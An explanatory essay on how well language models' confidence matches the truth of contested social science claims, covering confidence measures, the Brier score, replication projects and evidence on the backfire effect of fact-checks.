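# Calibration of Language Models on Contested Social Science Claims

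## What does it mean for a model to be calibrated on a claim about human behaviour?

A forecaster is calibrated when their confidence matches how often their forecasts turn out true. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), an experiment in teaching people to judge probabilities, uses the standard definition, in which 70% of the things a perfectly calibrated judge gives a 70% chance happen. Researchers first applied the idea to people, including weather forecasters, and now apply it to language models. Calibration matters most where the evidence is shaky, as it often is in social science.

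Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether fact-checks backfire by making people believe the falsehood more strongly. The chatbot replies that they do, because people defend their views when someone contradicts them. The reply doesn't include a "probably" or a percentage, or mention that researchers dispute the effect. Judging its calibration requires a number for the model's confidence and a definite claim that the number applies to, and the reply gives neither.

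### Reading a model's confidence

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a document, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into an assistant, largely by having people compare answers and rewarding the kind they prefer.

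*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities. If a base model put too much probability on some class of texts, scaling that probability down would reduce its prediction error, and training usually makes such easy improvements. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from single tokens to whole answers. It found that base models were well calibrated on question-answering tasks when they answered without first reasoning step by step, but that this calibration did not hold after post-training. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, also show that calibration on multiple-choice questions was good before reinforcement learning and worse after it.

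The argument shows only that a base model is calibrated at predicting text. This makes little difference for the capital of France, because what people write about it is correct. But a model could predict very well what writers say about the backfire effect and still be wrong about how people behave, if the writers were wrong. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out": base models reproduce errors in their training text.

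There are four ways to measure a finished model's confidence. A user can ask for a percentage, or go by the hedging words in the answer ("probably", "I think"). A researcher with access to the model's internals can look up the token probabilities, such as the probability of "Yes" as the first word of the reply, but many commercial services do not reveal these. The fourth way is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", have to count as agreeing, so Nakkiran and colleagues use a second model to sort replies by meaning before counting.

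These readings often disagree because each measures something different. A stated percentage, for example, is generated text and need not match the model's token probabilities. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared all four readings from 23 small and medium-sized open models on the same factual multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities tracked accuracy best, followed by agreement across samples, then hedging words, and finally stated percentages, which tended to be multiples of five. This ranking is not fixed, even for factual questions. When some of the models replied freely, without answer options, hedging words did better than token probabilities.

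Token probabilities have their own weakness, because they depend on the text that comes before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) fixed each model's answer to a trivia or exam question and changed only the surrounding prompt. The answers had an average token probability of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of 20 pairings of model and dataset, this change alone reversed whether stated or token confidence came out as better calibrated.

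Another problem with hedging words is whether a given phrase has a stable meaning. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this on 13 models in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, allowing for the possibility that a model uses "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently. For each phrase, they computed the model's average internal confidence when using it, measured by how rarely fresh samples contradicted the sentence. The phrases' meanings were fairly stable within one set of questions but shifted across sets. For GPT-5, the typical error in inferring internal confidence from the phrase rose from 0.11 within a set to 0.26 across sets. Hedges are also vague to human readers. When Terranova and colleagues asked English speakers what range of probabilities a hedged answer conveyed, the average range was 23 percentage points wide.

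Agreement across samples is easy to over-trust because it looks like the most objective reading, but a model can repeat a mistake as reliably as a fact. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. On 77% of the questions, at least four samples in five agreed, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found something similar on trivia in *The Alignment Paradox*. They took wrong answers that post-trained models had given with a probability of at least 95% and sampled each question ten more times; 68.4% of the errors came back as the same false answer. A user who asks about backfire ten times and gets "they do" each time has learned that the answer is stable, but not whether it is true.

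All of these tests used trivia, exam or science questions. They show that how well calibrated a model appears can depend on the reading used, but not which reading works best for claims about human behaviour. Most users have little choice of reading, because they see only the model's words and any percentage it states.

### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Calibration is a property of a set of claims, not a single claim. If a model gives the backfire claim 90% and the claim turns out false, that alone doesn't show the model is miscalibrated, because a calibrated model is wrong on a tenth of its 90% claims. Calling a model calibrated "on" a claim about behaviour is shorthand for saying that, among claims of that kind to which it gives the same confidence, the share that are true roughly matches that confidence.

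A model can appear well calibrated across a mixed set of claims and still be poorly calibrated on the social science claims within it. For example, a model might assign 90% probability to each of 1,000 claims, of which 900 are trivia and 100 concern human behaviour. If 846 of the trivia claims and 55 of the behavioural claims are true, the total is 901, and the model looks almost perfectly calibrated even though it is badly overconfident on the behavioural claims.

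The usual summary of a set of forecasts is the Brier score: the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. The score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The parts come from grouping the claims by the probability the model gave them. In a group with stated probability p, where a share h of the claims hold, the average squared gap is (p − h)² + h(1 − h). The first term, averaged over all claims, is the calibration error, which measures how far the stated probabilities are from the shares of claims that hold. If a share b of the whole set holds, the average of h(1 − h) equals b(1 − b) minus the average of (h − b)². The average of (h − b)² is the resolution, which measures how much the groups differ in how often their claims hold.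 The b(1 − b) term is the uncertainty, which depends only on the claims. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on prediction tournaments, calls it "the score to beat".

Many papers call the calibration error "reliability", which is confusing because a lower reliability is then better. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses that label when it applies the decomposition to a language model's forecasts on prediction markets. The decomposition is exact only when the model gave every claim in a group the same probability, so it is approximate when a group covers a range, such as 60% to 70%.

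A model might assign a probability of 90% to each of 100 claims about behaviour, of which 55 hold. That share is realistic, since *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 55.1% of 274 published claims replicated. The squared gap is 0.1², or 0.01, for each of the 55 claims that hold and 0.9², or 0.81, for each of the other 45. The average is 0.37, of which 0.1225 is calibration error (0.35 squared) and 0.2475 is uncertainty (0.55 times 0.45). Resolution is zero because the model gave every claim the same probability. The table compares this model with four others on the same 100 claims.

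| Forecast | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every claim | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 50% for every claim | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 55% for every claim | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 |
| 80% for 50 claims (40 hold), 30% for the other 50 (15 hold) | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.185 |
| 95% and 60% for the same two groups | 0.0563 | 0.0625 | 0.2413 |

If 55% of a set of claims are true, a forecaster who assigns 55% to every claim is perfectly calibrated but useless. Someone choosing between two ways of raising voter turnout would get the same 55% for both. This forecaster still has a much better Brier score than the confident model, so a score near 0.25 is little evidence that a model is useful on claims like these.

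The model in the bottom row is overconfident about every claim, and its score is barely better than that of the constant 55%. But it gives the stronger claims higher probabilities, so anyone who learned to read its 95% as 80% and its 60% as 30% would recover the full 0.185. Relabelling the output of the model that always gives 90% can at best turn it into the constant 55%.

In practice, too, calibration can improve with little gain in resolution. In the experiment reported in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged whether images showed cancerous blood cells. Those who had practised with a cautious AI display cut their calibration error from about 0.06 to 0.04, mostly by giving fewer extreme answers. Their resolution, meaning how well they told the cells apart, rose only slightly, and not clearly more than in the comparison groups. A language model could likewise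 become better calibrated by learning to add "the evidence is mixed" to every answer about psychology, without getting much better at telling true claims from false ones.

The Center for Open Science runs a contest in predicting which social science findings replicate. In the first round, the entrants' systems lacked resolution, since claims replicated about half the time whether the systems had scored them high or low.

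Studies of language models often report a different measure, the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the unsquared gap between confidence and accuracy. The 90% model in the table would get 0.35. The constant 55% forecast would get a perfect zero, so a good score on this measure alone does not show that a forecaster is informed.

### Four things "true" can mean

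Calibration can be measured only if something counts as the claim holding. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) reports a very small test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a confidence of about 87% on open-ended questions, which the study defined as having no single correct answer. No outcome could show whether that confidence was right, so it is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. Questions about human behaviour can have the same problem, because a user who asks whether fact-checks backfire may be asking any of four things.

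Whether a study found an effect is a question about the published record, and published experiments did report the backfire effect. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* distinguishes reproducibility, which means getting the same result by rerunning the same analysis on the same data, from robustness, which means that other reasonable analyses of those data agree. A paper can report a result that is neither reproducible nor robust.

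When a model predicts whether a finding will replicate, its calibration depends on what happens in new data, and that outcome is definite only once someone has fixed a criterion for success. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* applied thirteen criteria and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, so "70% likely to replicate" could be cautious or overconfident depending on the criterion used.

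The general claim "fact-checks backfire" specifies no population, topic or kind of correction, so it could be false even if an experiment on one false belief among one group of voters replicated perfectly. Nor does a failed replication show that a general claim is false, though answer keys sometimes imply that it does. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), a paper on making models more truthful, reprints benchmark questions about well-known psychology experiments, including one on what law of human psychology follows from Roy Baumeister's work on ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use. The reference answer is that the experiments "do not establish any law because they do not replicate". That is defensible as a statement about those experiments, but it does not settle whether self-control ever runs down with use. A model that learned to treat the two as one question would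 be too confident that it does not.

**How large is the effect?** A calibrated answer is a range, and the model's 90% ranges should contain the true value nine times in ten. *The statistical significance filter leads to overconfident expectations of replicability* (2017) shows that published effects tend to be too large when journals select results for statistical significance. Suppose a message shifts opinion by 2 points, and studies of it have a standard error of 2 points. Only estimates of about 4 points or more in that direction reach significance, so those that are published are at least about double the true effect. A model that had learned from those papers would be right that the effect exists but would overestimate its size.

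A model can be well calibrated on one of these questions and badly calibrated on another. A model that remembers abstracts very well might say 95% whenever a user asks if a study found something, and be right 95% of the time. If it also says 95% when asked whether the finding would hold up, and only 55% of the findings do, its calibration error on that second question is 0.16, which is worse than the 90% model's in the table. The unqualified "they do" about fact-checks has the same fault. It is accurate as a report of what some experiments found, but a user deciding whether to publish a correction will take it as a prediction about readers.

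## How far can replication results serve as the answer key?

To check whether the claims a model rates as 70% likely turn out to be true about 70% of the time, a researcher needs many claims about human behaviour with known outcomes. Large replication projects are the main source. Since 2015, teams of researchers have rerun several hundred published studies, and about half of the findings did not replicate. People call this record, and the loss of trust that followed, the replication crisis. Researchers can score a model's answers against replication results, but the score depends heavily on what counts as a successful replication, and a failed replication does not prove that the original claim was false.

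### Why published findings overstate the evidence

Most quantitative social science relies on tests of statistical significance. A test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. By convention, a result is significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

Small samples make some estimates too high and others too low, which alone does not inflate the average. The average is inflated when readers see only the significant estimates. In the earlier example, the message shifts opinion by 2 points and the studies have a standard error of 2 points. About one study in six will reach significance, and those will report an average shift of about 5 points. If the samples were sixteen times as large, the standard error would be half a point, nearly every study would reach significance, and the average published estimate would be close to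 2 points.

Selective reporting applies this filter inside a single study. A researcher who measures five independent outcomes of a treatment that does nothing has a 23% chance of getting at least one significant result. If the paper reports only that outcome, readers can't tell that it was picked from five. Trying several analyses and reporting only one that gives a significant result has the same effect.

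Publication bias filters whole studies. Null results stay unpublished, so an average of the published studies includes only those that happened to reach significance. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* found that 2,747 of 3,066 results (89.6%) reported in a sample of 200 papers were significant. Without any filter, a literature could reach that share only if nearly every effect it tested were real and nearly every study were large enough to detect it.

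### The large replication projects

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) was the first big test of replication in psychology. Its 270 contributors reran 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading journals, usually taking the last experiment in each article and using the original materials where they could get them. Only 36% of the positive findings were significant again in the same direction. The rate was 23% for the social psychology journal and 48% for the cognitive psychology journal.

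Experimental economics had a higher replication rate. In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016), 11 of 18 experiments from two top journals replicated. Colin Camerer, one of the researchers, said in Retraction Watch's *More than half of top-tier economics papers are replicable, study finds* (2016) that four of the other seven had clearly failed and three were near misses, with large effects that fell short of significance. Counting the near misses as successes would have raised the rate from 61% to 78%.

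Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, using samples that were on average about five times the size of the originals. Thirteen of the findings replicated. They estimated that even the real effects were only 71% as large as first reported, so the original papers contained both false positives and overestimates of real effects.

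*Many Labs 2*, from the same year, repeated each of 28 findings in about half of its 125 samples, rather than replicating each finding once. The samples included 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories.

The largest project is Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), which released its results in April 2026. DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded it to find out whether people or machines could judge the credibility of research. The organisers began with 3,900 papers from 2009 to 2018 and randomly chose 1,500 as eligible for replication. Teams then took on the studies they had the skills and money to repeat, and completed replications for 164 papers. Some teams collected new data, and others used existing data that the original study had not used.

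*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* gives two headline replication rates for SCORE. Of the 274 claims tested, 151 (55.1%) produced a significant result in the original direction. Some papers supplied several claims, and when every paper counts equally the rate is 49.3%. With that weighting, 40.4% of the results were null and 9.7% were significant in the opposite direction.

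| Project | Findings tested | Replicated | Size of replication effects relative to originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 97 | 36% | About half |
| Laboratory economics, 2016 | 18 | 61% | About two-thirds |
| *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 21 | 62% | About half |
| Many Labs 2, 2018 | 28 | 54% | About a quarter |
| SCORE, 2026 | 164 papers | 49% | About two-fifths |

Within SCORE, the replication rate by paper was 42.5% in economics, 47.2% in business, 49.0% in psychology, 51.1% in sociology, 52.0% in political science and 63.1% in education. The education figure comes from only 13 papers, and chance alone could easily produce a spread this wide. These data therefore give no good reason to expect a model to answer more confidently about a finding in economics than about one in psychology.

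### The choice of criterion

All the rates in the table count a replication as successful if it found a significant effect in the original direction. SCORE also applied twelve other criteria, and six of the thirteen show how much the success rate can differ depending on the criterion.

| Criterion | What counts as success | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | The original and replication data, pooled, give a significant effect in the original direction | 74.8% |
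| Small telescopes | The replication effect is not significantly smaller than one the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | 69.3% |
| Prediction interval | The replication estimate lies in the range expected from the sampling error of both studies | 51.2% |
| Significance and direction | The replication is significant in the original direction | 49.3% |
| Bayes factor | The replication data favour an effect over no effect by more than ten to one | 35.5% |
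| Original effect in replication interval | The original estimate lies inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | 28.6% |

The same replication can succeed by one criterion and fail by another. Suppose an original study found a correlation of 0.25 among 206 people, and a replication with 545 people finds 0.15. (The 0.25 and both sample sizes are SCORE's medians.) The replication's 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with its data, runs from about 0.07 to 0.23. The replication succeeds by significance and direction because the interval lies above zero, but it fails by the last criterion in the table because the interval excludes 0.25. If the replication had instead found 0.05, it would not have been significant, but pooling it with the original would still give a significant correlation of about 0.1, a success by meta-analysis. However, any luck or selective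 reporting that inflated the original result would also inflate the pooled estimate.

Suppose that a model gives the SCORE findings an average probability of 60% of replicating. With the same answers, the model is overconfident by 11 percentage points if replication is judged by significance and direction, overconfident by 31 points under the strictest criterion, and underconfident by 15 points under the most lenient.

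Even with a fixed criterion for successful replication, SCORE's replication rate depends on whether one counts claims or papers. By claim, the 95% confidence interval is 49.2% to 60.9%, so a model whose predicted chances of replication average 60% might be right on average. By paper, the interval is 43.8% to 54.7%, and the same model is too confident.

A test of a model therefore has to specify its criterion for replication and its unit of counting, and include the criterion in the question. Without a criterion, asking whether a finding "will replicate" is ambiguous. The choice of criterion also affects resolution, because the criteria differ in which findings they classify as successful, as well as how many. The median correlation between pairs of criteria was 0.51.

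Researchers disagree about which criterion is best. In *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, Lakens (2026) argues that only one is coherent, while the SCORE researchers think reasonable people can disagree. In *Evaluation of replication success*, López-Nicolás (2026) simulated the criteria under conditions like SCORE's and found that, at typical sample sizes, no criterion could reliably determine whether a single finding had replicated. Significance and direction is still a sensible default for testing models. It is easy to state in a prompt, it was the only criterion SCORE could apply to every paper, and the earlier projects also used it. But it ignores effect size, so a tiny effect in a huge sample counts as a full success.

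### How often barely significant findings replicate

The chance that a finding replicates averages about 50% but differs widely between findings, and the original p-value accounts for some of the differences. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimated how often a finding with a given p-value would be significant again, in the same direction, if someone repeated the study with the same sample size. For a p-value of 0.05, the estimates were 25% in experimental economics, 22% in psychology and 10% in social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. For a p-value of 0.01, they were 40%, 37% and 23%.

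These numbers look surprisingly low, but the reasoning behind them is simple. Let z be the true effect divided by the study's standard error. A positive result is significant when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, so a repeat of the study succeeds with probability

1 − Φ(1.96 − z)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the true effect were exactly as large as a barely significant estimate, z would be 1.96 and the chance of success would be 50%. But in these fields most true effects behind such estimates are smaller, and the studies crossed the line with the help of luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Vu and Faridani estimated how common true effects of each size are in each field, then averaged the formula over the effects that could lie behind a given p-value.

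They checked the method against 70 actual replications, allowing for the replications' larger samples. Its Brier score was 0.216, against 0.25 for always predicting 50%, and its probabilities closely matched the observed success rates. So p-values carry some information about which findings will replicate. A language model that treats a finding as established when the abstract reports "p = 0.049" is not using that information.

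Publication bias does not lower these estimates. A journal that selects on p-values is equally likely to publish any finding with a p-value of 0.05, whether the true effect is large or zero. The selection therefore changes how many such findings are published, but not what share of them would replicate. The low rates come from small studies of small effects. They are compatible with SCORE's 49%, because many published p-values are well below 0.05 and SCORE's replications typically had much larger samples than the originals.

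### What a failed replication leaves open

A replication can fail because the world has changed or because the new setting differs in a way that affects the result. The SCORE researchers give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it years later could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and each choice rests on an assumption about what produced the original result.

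*Many Labs 2* is the best evidence that such differences don't explain most failures. If a finding had failed only because of where researchers tested it, it should have appeared in some of the other samples. But of the effects that were close to zero overall, only one varied significantly between samples. Effect sizes depended more on which effect was being studied than on the sample or setting. All the samples came from the same period, so this evidence is weaker for claims about politics or media, where the relevant difference may be when a study was run.

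The 2018 project gives a second reason to doubt that failed replications were due to flaws in the new studies. According to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018), the teams had original materials for all but one study, and the original authors endorsed all but two of the protocols. Researchers betting on the results in advance also predicted 18 of the 21 correctly, which would be hard if failures came from accidents in the new studies.

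The objection that replications have low power, meaning too small a chance of detecting a real effect, is stronger. Replicators usually choose a sample large enough to detect the effect that the original paper reported, and that effect is probably inflated. The 2015 psychology replications had an average of 92% power to detect the reported effects. A study with that much power has only about a 39% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one reported, so some of the failed replications must have missed real effects. Camerer and colleagues used much larger samples for this reason, and eight of the 21 findings they tested still failed to replicate. The replications in SCORE had a median power of 99.6%, again measured against the original effects. But their median correlation was 0.10, and a replication of median size would detect a true correlation of that size only about 65% of the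 time.

Vu and Faridani estimate that in experimental economics, before any replication, a finding with a p-value of 0.05 has a 16% chance of having a true effect close to zero. A successful replication of the same size lowers that chance to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%, because studies that small often miss real effects. Larger replications are more informative, whether they succeed or fail.

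Treating every failed replication as a false claim can make a model look overconfident when it isn't. Suppose that 60% of a set of claims are true, that replications of true claims succeed 80% of the time, and that replications of false claims succeed 2.5% of the time. About 49% of the claims will then replicate. A model that gives the claims an average probability of 60% of being true is exactly right on average, but it will appear overconfident by 11 points. A test can avoid this error by asking the model for the probability that a specified replication will succeed and scoring only that answer. The resulting score can't be used as a measure of how well the model judges whether the claims are true.

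Whether a result replicates is a weaker guide to whether a claim is true when the claim is general. The Open Science Collaboration picked one statistical result from each article, and it warns that this result was not necessarily central to the article's aims. A user is more likely to ask about the article's thesis. Successful replications can mislead as well as failed ones, because an original study and its replication may share a flawed measure or confounding factor that makes the result repeatable but the explanation wrong.

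Nor can a researcher take 49% or 55% as the right confidence for social science claims in general. Devezer and Buzbas argue in a 2026 preprint, summarised by Rubin in *Critical Metascience Roundup*, that averaging replication rates across very different literatures gives a number with no stable meaning. SCORE's rate describes positive quantitative findings from prominent journals that someone had the resources to repeat. It does not cover qualitative research or claims of no effect. A model could therefore be well calibrated on SCORE but badly calibrated on questions such as whether nudges have no effect.

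### Old papers and remembered answers

SCORE's papers date from 2009 to 2018, and research practice has changed since. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) suggests that reforms such as mandatory sharing of data and code may have made newer work more repeatable. There is little replication evidence for this, and within SCORE's ten years the success rate did not change significantly with year of publication. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, looked at 64 articles from 2024 and 2025. Independent teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles when they started from the authors' final dataset, but only 28.4% from the raw data. These were reruns on the same data, so they don't show how many of the newer findings would hold up in new data. SCORE's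 results therefore can't establish whether a model is right to give recent papers more than a 50% chance of replicating.

Another problem is that a model's training data may include the replication results. The early projects drew wide press coverage, and their results have been public for years. If a model gives a famous failed experiment a 5% chance of replicating, that estimate may come from reports of the failure. The training data may also include the original papers. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce published results from a paper's text, notes that its models may have been pretrained on the manuscripts or code.

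How much this contamination matters depends on the purpose of the test. A user who asks about a well-known experiment benefits if the model can report that the experiment failed to replicate, and old results can be used to test for that. But no one has tried to replicate most published findings. If the test is meant to show how far to trust a model on those findings, memorized answers will make its calibration and resolution look better than they are.

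The cleanest protection against leaked results is to use results that appeared after the model's training data ended. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, did this with planned studies, most of them randomised trials. The models read each study's public registration, without web access, and predicted results that first became public in 2026. Vivalt also asked them to report any findings they recalled. They reported none for the 39 papers that passed the date check, but they did recognise some results from papers excluded because of earlier disclosures, which suggests that the question can catch some leaks. Vivalt also checked the results after removing the papers that the models had predicted most accurately, since leaked results would probably be among them.

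This protection reduces the number of papers that can be used. Vivalt tested GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the study, only on papers from May 2026 onwards, which left 21 of the 36 papers in the main sample. SCORE's results came out on 1 April, so they may already be in that model's training data. Fresh trials also don't test whether a model has the right doubts about an old, much-cited result, only whether it can predict a new one.

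### Other answer keys

Expert forecasts are the cheapest alternative, and researchers can collect them for findings that nobody has retested. The Center for Open Science reports that two groups of human forecasters were right about SCORE's replications 76% and 78% of the time. That makes experts a useful comparison for a model but a poor answer key, because a model could be marked wrong for correct answers when the experts were mistaken. Their errors may also be systematic. *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* cites evidence that researchers tend to overestimate replication rates, so a model trained to match them would probably learn to be overconfident too.

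Meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies, uses more of the evidence than a single pass or fail. Simple pooling carries over the bias in the published studies, but some methods try to correct for it. When López-Nicolás applied such methods to SCORE's pairs of studies, the combined estimates were much closer to the replication than to the original. For questions about effect size, meta-analysis is a better answer key than pass or fail because it gives an estimate to compare with the model's. The choice of criterion still matters, since the share of pairs in which the analysis ruled out a zero effect ranged from 59.2% to 81.3% depending on the method.

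Preregistered studies across many laboratories give the strongest evidence on a single finding. The researchers fix the analysis in advance, so they can't pick the best-looking result afterwards, and the combined sample is large enough to detect small effects. *Many Labs 2* replicated 15 of its 28 findings at the usual threshold of p < 0.05 and 14 at p < 0.0001, so the exact threshold hardly mattered. When a contested claim has been tested this way, the result is the best check on a model's answer. But there are too few of these studies to measure calibration well. With 28 findings, the 95% interval around a replication rate of 54% runs from about 35% to 72%, which is too wide to show whether a model whose confidence averages 60% is overconfident.

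## What does the evidence say about persuasion, backfire and attitude change?

People ask chatbots whether fact-checks backfire, whether campaigns win votes by knocking on doors, and whether nudges work. Later studies weakened or overturned a famous early finding on each question. To judge a model's answers, a reader needs to know what the later evidence supports, how large the effects are and where they hold.

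### The original backfire study

Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, tested whether news reports can correct false political beliefs. In autumn 2005 they gave 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news article. In it, President Bush defended the Iraq war by warning that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. In half of the experimental conditions, the article also included a correction describing the Duelfer Report's finding that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. The students then rated their agreement with a long statement saying that Iraq had an active weapons programme and large stockpiles, and that Saddam Hussein had hidden or destroyed them just before US troops arrived.

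Among conservatives, 32% of those who did not receive the correction agreed with the statement, compared with 64% of those who did. Among everyone else, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it. Nyhan and Reifler called the higher agreement among corrected conservatives a backfire effect. They suggested that people who argue vigorously against unwelcome information may end up with more reasons for their original view than they started with.

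Only 33 of the students were conservatives. A rough 95% interval for the difference between the two conservative groups, calculated from the percentages, runs from about zero to 65 points. The paper also reports the first failure to replicate the result, in spring 2006, when the Iraq correction, tested with a simpler article and question, made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. A correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue did backfire, with agreement rising from 36% to 67% among 60 conservatives. But a correction of the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research had no significant effect on liberals, and a fifth experiment, mentioned in a footnote, found no notable effect.

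Backfire appeared in two of five experiments, and the paper concluded only that corrections "can sometimes increase" misperceptions. *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) describes how news coverage and later research turned this result into a general rule. A model that answers "yes, because people defend their views" repeats that rule, which the original experiments did not support.

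### Why the effect disappeared

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) looked for more cases of backfire. The final version of the paper covers five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues chosen because they were polarising. No correction caused backfire. An earlier version had found it on one of 36 issues, weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Wood told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that the effect appeared with a convoluted survey question and disappeared with a simpler one.

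Unreliable measurement can explain why some studies find backfire and others don't. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, ran two experiments, with 388 and 532 people. Participants rated 21 false claims from 0 to 10, about half of them saw corrections, and all rated the claims again three weeks later. In the first experiment, belief in the average claim rose by at least two points for 13% of the people who saw corrections and 24% of those who saw none, so the 13% is not evidence of backfire. No claim in either experiment showed such rises significantly more often with a correction than without.

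The claims with the least stable ratings showed the most apparent backfire, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 between stability and the rate of increase. Claims that people considered important or believed strongly did not backfire more, which counts against the theory that people are defending cherished beliefs. The exact correlations are uncertain because there were only 21 claims. Swire-Thompson and colleagues also point out that this kind of backfire has appeared only in subgroups, and in different subgroups from study to study. Noise explains this pattern too, because splitting a sample several ways makes chance results more likely, just as measuring several outcomes does.

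The best remaining evidence for backfire involves corrections from political opponents. In a 2023 preprint covered by Nieman Lab, Reinero, Harris and colleagues ran three experiments in which a total of 1,217 people saw a false tweet and then a correction from another account. Belief in the tweet rose after about a quarter of the corrections, and a rise was 52% more likely when the correction came from the opposing political side. On average, corrections still lowered belief by 3.7, 9.3 and 5.9 points out of 100 in the three experiments.

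Weaker corrections from opponents are enough to explain the 52% figure, even if no correction strengthened anyone's belief. Suppose that ratings fluctuate between two askings with a standard deviation of 10 points, that a correction from one's own side lowers belief by 8 points, and that one from the other side lowers it by 5. By chance alone, 21% of people would then give a higher rating after their own side's correction and 31% after an opponent's, an increase of almost half. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025), a smaller experiment with 216 people, found that partisan fact-checkers reduced false beliefs without backfire.

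The newest dispute is over how well corrections of science myths work. In *A Meta-Analysis of Correction Effects in Science-Relevant Misinformation* (2023), Chan and Albarracín combined 245 effect sizes and found an average of d = 0.11, not distinguishable from zero. (The measure d is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.) Butler, DeGutis and colleagues reject that conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). Chan and Albarracín defend their approach in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), but they distinguish the effect of a correction, which they put at d = 0.39, from the influence that misinformation keeps afterwards.

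Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, found that the strength of the original result depended on the method of analysis. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, objects to averaging these studies at all, because the averages mix good studies with badly designed ones. A model should therefore express uncertainty about how well science corrections work on average. It has much less reason to express uncertainty about backfire, because even the lower estimate points toward corrections helping. Nyhan now calls backfire "extremely rare in practice", and the American Psychological Association's 2025 consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, calls it "fairly rare".

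### Corrections fade, and rarely change political preferences

A user who says "fact-checks don't work" may mean that they backfire, that they wear off or that they don't change votes. The evidence differs for each claim, so a model that treats all three as one will be wrong about at least one.

Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2022) provide the most useful single set of numbers in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*. They tested real PolitiFact fact-checks during the 2020 US election, usually within about two weeks of the false claim appearing. Reading the false claim raised belief in it by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale, and reading the fact-check as well lowered belief by 10.5 points. Of 24 tests, 20 showed a significant reduction in belief and none showed backfire.

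The article also reported, incorrectly, that 66% of the effect remained after one week and 50% after more than two weeks. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* (2026), based on a full rerun of the analysis of all 17,629 participants, corrects these figures to 48.9% and 34.3%. The second corrected figure is not distinguishable from zero. Of the six claims that the researchers followed for more than two weeks, only one still had a detectable effect. A model whose training data includes the article but not the errata may give the withdrawn numbers.

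Other studies have also found that effects shrink, but at different rates. Coppock and colleagues cite two earlier projects, one conducted in three countries and the other in ten, in which about 40% of the effect remained after two weeks. Carey and colleagues (2022), in *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions*, found that the gains from fact-checks disappeared within weeks in the United States and Great Britain, even when people saw corrections repeatedly. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports two experiments with 6,983 people in total, in which effects also decayed but reminders prolonged them.

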